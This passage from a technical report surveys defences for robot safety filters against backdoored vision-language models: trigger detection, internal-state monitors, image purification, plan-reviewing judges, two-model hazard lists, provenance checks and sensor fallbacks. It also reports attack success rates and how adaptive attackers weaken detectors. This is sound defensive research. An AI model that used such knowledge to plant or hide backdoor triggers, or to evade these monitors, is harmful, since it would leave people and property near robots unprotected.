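A simulator can place objects, move cameras and change the light without a physical setup. HazardArena draws on more than 2,000 digital objects, enough for the search described above. But a backdoor trained on a particular mug may not be triggered by a generic digital one, so the integrator would need to scan the objects at the site. A trigger may also work differently in rendered images than in real camera images.

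Simulating the arm's movements is slow. Runs by Valle and colleagues averaged about 20 seconds each, and at that speed 200,000 tests would take 45 days. An integrator who only needs the hazard list can render the pictures without simulating the movements.

The security company VicOne says that its commercial product Radeis can test how manipulated images affect robots in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. The claim appears in *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article in The Robot Report that VicOne paid for. The article gives no detection rates, so it is not evidence that Radeis would find a backdoor.

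### A related test on detectors with real implants

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test on models with real implants. Its method, TRACE, checks single pictures while a detector is in use. It also adds a harmless object, but looks for a trigger already in the picture. To find triggers that make objects disappear, it pastes a stop sign at many positions, because detectors normally recognise stop signs anywhere. Near a trigger, the detector's confidence in the stop sign drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger completely, the confidence recovers, and objects that the trigger had hidden may reappear.

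Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 backdoored detectors. For a standard disappearance attack on COCO images, TRACE scored a picture with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it 86% to 88% of the time, depending on the detector. For a backdoor triggered by two ordinary things appearing together, a person and an umbrella, it did so 75% to 82% of the time. Attackers who knew the method reduced the figure for disappearance attacks to 58% in one setting, not far above chance, while the attack still worked 75% of the time.

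TRACE looks at a single picture, but its covering effect suggests a second acceptance test. The integrator sets up the robot's real workplace with everything that is normally there, then removes one object at a time. Apart from hazards that the object was hiding or making safe, no new hazard should appear on the list:

E(S − o) ⊆ E(S)

With 40 objects, 20 hazards and 10 views, this test takes 8,000 queries, a little over two hours. It also detects triggers made of two objects without extra queries, because removing either the person or the umbrella switches the backdoor off. It would also reveal an upside-down cup used as a trigger, even if nobody had thought to test cups upside down. Like the insertion test, this is a proposal that nobody in these studies tried on a constraint extractor, and it can't find a trigger that the attacker brings in later.

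## Tests of checks that run while the robot works

A check that runs while the robot works might catch a trigger that an attacker brings in after the acceptance tests, because the trigger has to reach the model to do harm. But the check has far less time than an engineer testing the model with staged scenes. Researchers have mostly built such checks for detectors, planners and robot policies, and none of their tests used a VLM that supplies a safety filter's constraints.

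### Unusual activity inside the model

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, built a monitor for vision-language-action models (VLAs). The model cuts each camera image into patches, and the monitor computes an uncertainty for every patch in every layer:

U = V ÷ (E + 2V)

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. E is the total evidence, which is large when the model's internal state at that patch points strongly to particular tokens. In an ordinary scene, U varies from patch to patch, but it becomes nearly uniform when a trigger is in view. The monitor combines five statistics of these values into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using only clean runs.

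After an alarm, the software searches for a small region, at most 16 of the 256 patches, that brings the score back to normal when masked. It paints over that region and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region qualifies, the robot should stop.

In simulation, the monitor raised an alarm in 1,989 of 2,000 episodes with BadVLA's trigger and in all 2,000 episodes with INFUSE, an attack designed to survive later training on clean data. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15% per episode, or 1.5 false alarms a day for a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day. With the trigger in view, the policies completed 84% to 98% of tasks with the repair and none without it.

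The monitor added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each call in clean episodes, while the policy itself took a little over 100 milliseconds. The averages for triggered episodes imply that a call takes roughly 0.4 seconds longer when it starts the search for a region.

The results on a real six-joint arm were weaker. A purple wooden block reduced successes on two tasks from 17 and 28 in 30 runs to one each, and the defence raised them to 15 and 24.

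The detection rates are per episode, and the monitor sees many images in each episode. In triggered episodes, the search for a region ran in only 3% to 8% of calls, possibly because the software reuses a region once it has found it. If a VLM lists the hazards only once, the monitor would have only one chance to detect the backdoor. BadVLA also disrupts the policy so badly that it can't complete its task, whereas a VLM that leaves out one laptop may be disturbed much less internally.

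The threshold depends on the workplace too. In a separate test on recorded data, the monitor wrongly flagged 17% of clean samples when calibrated on five clean examples, and 2.5% when calibrated on 40. Fu and colleagues make no claims about semantic triggers or about attackers who train the model to keep its score normal. In a small trial of such training, the monitor still caught all 50 triggered episodes for each of two models.

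The monitor reads the model's internal states, so an integrator could adapt it to an open-weight VLM but not to a closed service. The repair step is risky for constraint extraction because, like the input cleaning in the industrial-arm study, it may paint over a hazard. It would be safer to extract one list of hazards from the original image and another from the repaired image, then keep every hazard that appears on either list.

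### Agreement across damaged copies of an image

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) alters the image, whereas asking the same model repeatedly about an unchanged image leaves the trigger intact. The software makes 45 copies of the image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. An image generator restores lost detail in every copy, and the detector runs on all of them. The software groups boxes that have the same object name and nearly the same position, and keeps an object if about ten boxes match.

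The method relies on the detector still finding real objects after most kinds of damage to the image, while a trigger works after some kinds and fails after others. A hidden laptop has to reappear in only about a quarter of the damaged copies to be kept, so the rule tends to keep hazards. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on two detectors, using a chessboard pattern and a Poké Ball sticker as triggers. The table gives the success rates of attacks that make objects disappear.

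| Detector, dataset | Chessboard, undefended | Chessboard, defended | Sticker, undefended | Sticker, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 96.5% | 20.8% | 98.5% | 35.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.3% | 18.9% | 57.7% | 17.8% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.9% | 25.4% | 99.5% | 26.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 81.7% | 28.0% | 76.1% | 21.3% |

Roughly a fifth to a third of the attacks still succeeded against the defence. It did better against attacks that used the chessboard trigger to make the model give a wrong name, cutting their success rate to between 1.5% and 17.4%. When the trigger was the sticker, which is the most like something found in a workshop, 20% to 46% of these wrong-name attacks still worked. Plain single-colour patches were even harder to neutralise.

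ODPure returns a corrected set of boxes instead of an alarm, so its mistakes on ordinary objects reduce accuracy. With the chessboard, the defended detector's mean average precision was at most 2.7 points below its clean score, and in several settings it was higher.

The defence needs 45 restorations and 45 detector runs per image. If each restoration hypothetically took one second, the restorations would take 45 seconds for AEGIS's single image and about 38 minutes for the map of 50 images used by Brunke and colleagues' arm, unless several processors shared the work.

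### A language model that reviews the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge a robot's plan. The software first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the scene description. The judge then receives one action at a time, along with the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far, and decides whether the action is malicious. If it isn't, the software calls the model again to work out how the action changes the scene. Al Nahian's group had earlier built the MuTRAP attack on robot planners, but here the team inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans instead of using a backdoored planner.

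They compared this step-by-step review with a single review of the whole plan. Recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Whole plan, precision | Whole plan, recall | Step by step, precision | Step by step, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
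| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the step-by-step review mainly added false alarms. For instance, judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away. If half the test plans were harmless, Grok-3-mini would have stopped about 43% of the harmless ones in the step-by-step review and 7% in a single review. The step-by-step review did help three other models, which caught only 51% to 79% of malicious plans in a single review. Altaweel and colleagues do not report how long the step-by-step review takes, but it needs two model calls per accepted step, so a ten-step plan would take 20 seconds at one second per call.

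PROTEA would probably not detect a missing constraint. It assumes a correct description of the scene, so if the VLM has left out the laptop, the judge has no information about it. Even if the description were complete, the software would remove the laptop before passing the scene to the judge, because a plan to carry a cup to a shelf doesn't involve a laptop beside the route.

### A second check that takes eight seconds

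In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) compared a robot's commands with the user's instructions. A language model turned each instruction into a speed, a turning rate and a duration for a small wheeled robot. A backdoored adapter was designed to make the model command a left turn when the instruction contained the phrase "robot car". The attack succeeded 83% of the time, averaged over four models.

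The team then added a second language model, Llama-3-8B, which read the instruction and the proposed command and blocked the command if the two didn't match. The attack success rate fell to about 20%, and roughly a quarter of the hijacked commands still got through. Normal accuracy stayed about the same, but the delay from instruction to movement rose from under one second to between eight and nine seconds. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot JSON Backdoor*, a catalogue entry on the attack, notes that no independent reproduction is on record.

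The checker's comparison was easy because "forward" and a left turn plainly disagree. In constraint extraction, no instruction lists the hazards, so the checker has to look at the scene itself. The 20% figure therefore doesn't apply to hazard lists, but the delay is a useful guide.

Brunke and colleagues' filter runs 45 times a second. A check that takes eight to nine seconds cannot be run on every command, because the filter would go through 360 to 405 cycles during each check, and an arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 80 to 90 cm.

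The list of hazards changes much less often. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS with a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm. The VLM names the hazard once, before the arm moves. The filter then corrects commands at a nominal 20 times a second, taking 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. A simple image tracker updates the hazard's position every fifth step. In this design, a nine-second check of the VLM's answer would delay only the start of each episode. A robot that waited nine seconds in every ten minutes would lose 1.5% of its working time, rising to 30% if it waited nine seconds in every 30 seconds.

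Agarwal's tracker follows only the hazard that the VLM named at the start. If somebody puts down a laptop halfway through the task, the robot needs another way to detect the change, such as comparing two depth images. It could then avoid the changed area until the check is finished.

### Two models and one combined list

RoboGuard relies entirely on one trusted language model to write its safety rules, and a second stage only enforces them. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports that every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard traced back to an error in those rules.

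An integrator could instead give the same scene to two models, A and B, and keep every hazard that either reports:

H = H_A ∪ H_B

A hazard then goes undetected only if both models miss it. Suppose each model misses 1% of hazards on clean scenes, and the backdoor always works when the trigger is in view.

| Situation | Chance that the combined list lacks a given hazard |
|---|---|
| No trigger, independent errors | 0.01% |
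| No trigger, B misses 30% of what A misses | 0.3% |
| Trigger works on A only | 1% |
| Trigger works on both | 100% |

The pair's protection against a backdoor in A is exactly as good as B alone. If q is the chance that B has the same implant, the chance of losing the hazard with the trigger in view is

q + (1 − q) × 1%

With q at 5%, the result is about 6%. Halving B's ordinary miss rate would lower it only to 5.5%, while halving q would lower it to 3.5%. An integrator choosing the second model should therefore care more about where that model came from than about a small gain in accuracy.

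A miss rate of 1% is realistic only for text questions. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and GPT-5.5 judged danger from images in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, one had a miss rate of 44% and the other 47%. A pair of models with those rates would miss 21% of dangers even if their errors were independent. If one of them had a backdoor, the pair's miss rate would be that of the other model, 44% or 47%.

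The two models also need separate routes from the camera to the filter. If both receive their images or object names through a backdoored module like TrojanRobot's, that module can mislead both. If both rely on the same Segment Anything masks, B may correctly report a laptop that has no position in the robot's map, so B needs its own way to locate the objects it names.

### Judging whether two models share an origin

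Different brand names are weak evidence that a model and its checker have separate origins. The models that Xie and Wei-Kocsis attacked included Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training a Llama model from Meta. The checker was also a Llama model. The check could still work because the backdoor was in an adapter that the checker didn't use. If the backdoor had been in a base model that both shared, it could have affected the checker too.

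This is harder to see with VLMs because they often combine parts from several publishers. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. An integrator who used LLaVA-1.5 to check a system based on CLIP might be relying on the same image encoder twice, so a mug that fooled the system could also fool the check.

The integrator can start from the bills of materials and trace each part separately:

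- The image encoder and the language model should each come from a different base.
- The two models shouldn't share an adapter, a fine-tuning contractor or a contractor's dataset.
- Neither should have learned mainly from the other's answers, since a backdoored teacher may pass on its behaviour if the training images include the trigger.
- Shared public datasets deserve a note in the records, because a poisoned one could reach both models. Two large VLMs will rarely have no data in common, and publishers often don't disclose what they used.

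If the models' weights are open, the integrator can also compare them directly. Two fine-tunes of one base model usually have nearly identical weights in most layers, while models trained from separate random starting points do not. A close match is therefore strong evidence of a common origin, but a poor match is weaker evidence of separate origins, because somebody can reorder a network's internal units without changing its answers.

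Comparing the models' mistakes can also help detect a common implant. If two models each miss 1% of 10,000 staged hazards and their errors are independent, they should miss about one hazard in common. Thirty shared misses would show that the errors are related, perhaps only because some laptops are hard to see. But few shared misses wouldn't rule out a common implant, since an implant has no effect until its trigger is in view.

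### What the longer list costs

Combining lists of constraints also combines their mistakes. In Brunke and colleagues' benchmark, the language model listed about 66 unnecessary constraints for every 100 true ones. Adding a second model of the same quality could raise that number to as many as 132, which would lower the share of true constraints in the list from 60% to 43%.

Many unnecessary constraints only cause a detour, but some block the task. If each of the two models independently produces an unnecessary blocking constraint in 2% of scenes, using both raises the rate to about 4%. A robot that handles 50 scenes a day would then stop needlessly about twice a day instead of once. Operators who have to restart it may be tempted to switch the second model off.

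Extra constraints can also leave the filter's optimisation problem without a solution, in which case Agarwal's implementation runs the policy's original command. With this default, adding a constraint could remove all protection, so an integrator who combines constraint lists should make the robot stop when there is no solution.

Disagreements between models A and B are worth recording because a repeated pattern is stronger evidence of tampering than a single case. If each model independently misses 1% of real hazards, about 2% of those hazards will appear on only one model's list even without a backdoor. If A repeatedly misses hazards that B reports, and the same mug is in the picture each time, the integrator can remove the mug and test A again.

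### Fallbacks that need no VLM

Some protection can remain in place whatever the VLM reports. It has to use sensors and rules that the VLM cannot change.

| Fallback | Hazards it covers | Hazards it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collision limits from raw depth data | Striking anything that the sensor registers | Water above a laptop, a candle near balloons |
| Fixed keep-out zones | Known hazards that stay in one place | Anything that somebody moves or brings in |
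| Certified person detection | A knife, flame or heavy load near a person | Damage to objects, people who must work within reach |
| Treating unlabelled regions as unsafe | Objects that the models fail to report | Dangerous objects with a harmless label |

Collision limits should come directly from a sensor, as they do with Feng and colleagues' laser scanner, rather than from object masks that a backdoor could erase. However, depth cameras often miss glass.

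A fixed zone is a volume that an engineer marks as off-limits to the arm, such as the space above a desk where staff keep their laptops. The rule can depend on the task, for example by applying whenever the robot's program has it carrying liquids, but it does not protect a laptop on another table.

Certified person detection usually means a light curtain or a safety laser scanner. Such a device doesn't recognise people. It registers that something has entered its zone and stops or slows the robot. ISO 13855, the standard for placing these devices, sets the minimum distance in its basic form as

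S = K × T + C

The safety distance is K × T + C, where K is a person's approach speed, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for reaching past the device. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a stopping time of half a second, the distance is 80 cm plus C. Stopping the arm at this distance protects a person from a knife even if the VLM has mislabelled it as a spoon. If people have to work beside the arm, the integrator can limit its speed and force instead, but a knife can cut at forces that would be harmless from a blunt gripper.

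Treating unlabelled regions as unsafe comes closest to replacing a missing semantic constraint. Park and colleagues' filter does this for collisions. For spills, the robot may carry water above an object only if the object's label is on an approved list of things that water can't harm. If an implant erases the laptop's label or mask, the depth sensor still detects something there, and the filter blocks the space above it. The attacker must instead make the model label the laptop as something on the list. If the integrator uses two models and requires both to approve the object, the attacker has to fool both.

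This rule reduces the space the robot can use. Ten unknown objects on a table of one square metre, each blocking an area of 20 by 20 cm, would close off 40% of the table to an arm carrying water. The rule could probably work at a fixed workstation with a few dozen familiar parts, but it would make a household robot stop often.

The caution and rotation answers are easier to replace. An integrator can apply the cautious setting and the rotation penalty to every object, so a backdoor can't switch them off. With Brunke and colleagues' settings, the arm's speed limit near a boundary would be a quarter of the normal limit, even when the arm carries a dry sponge.
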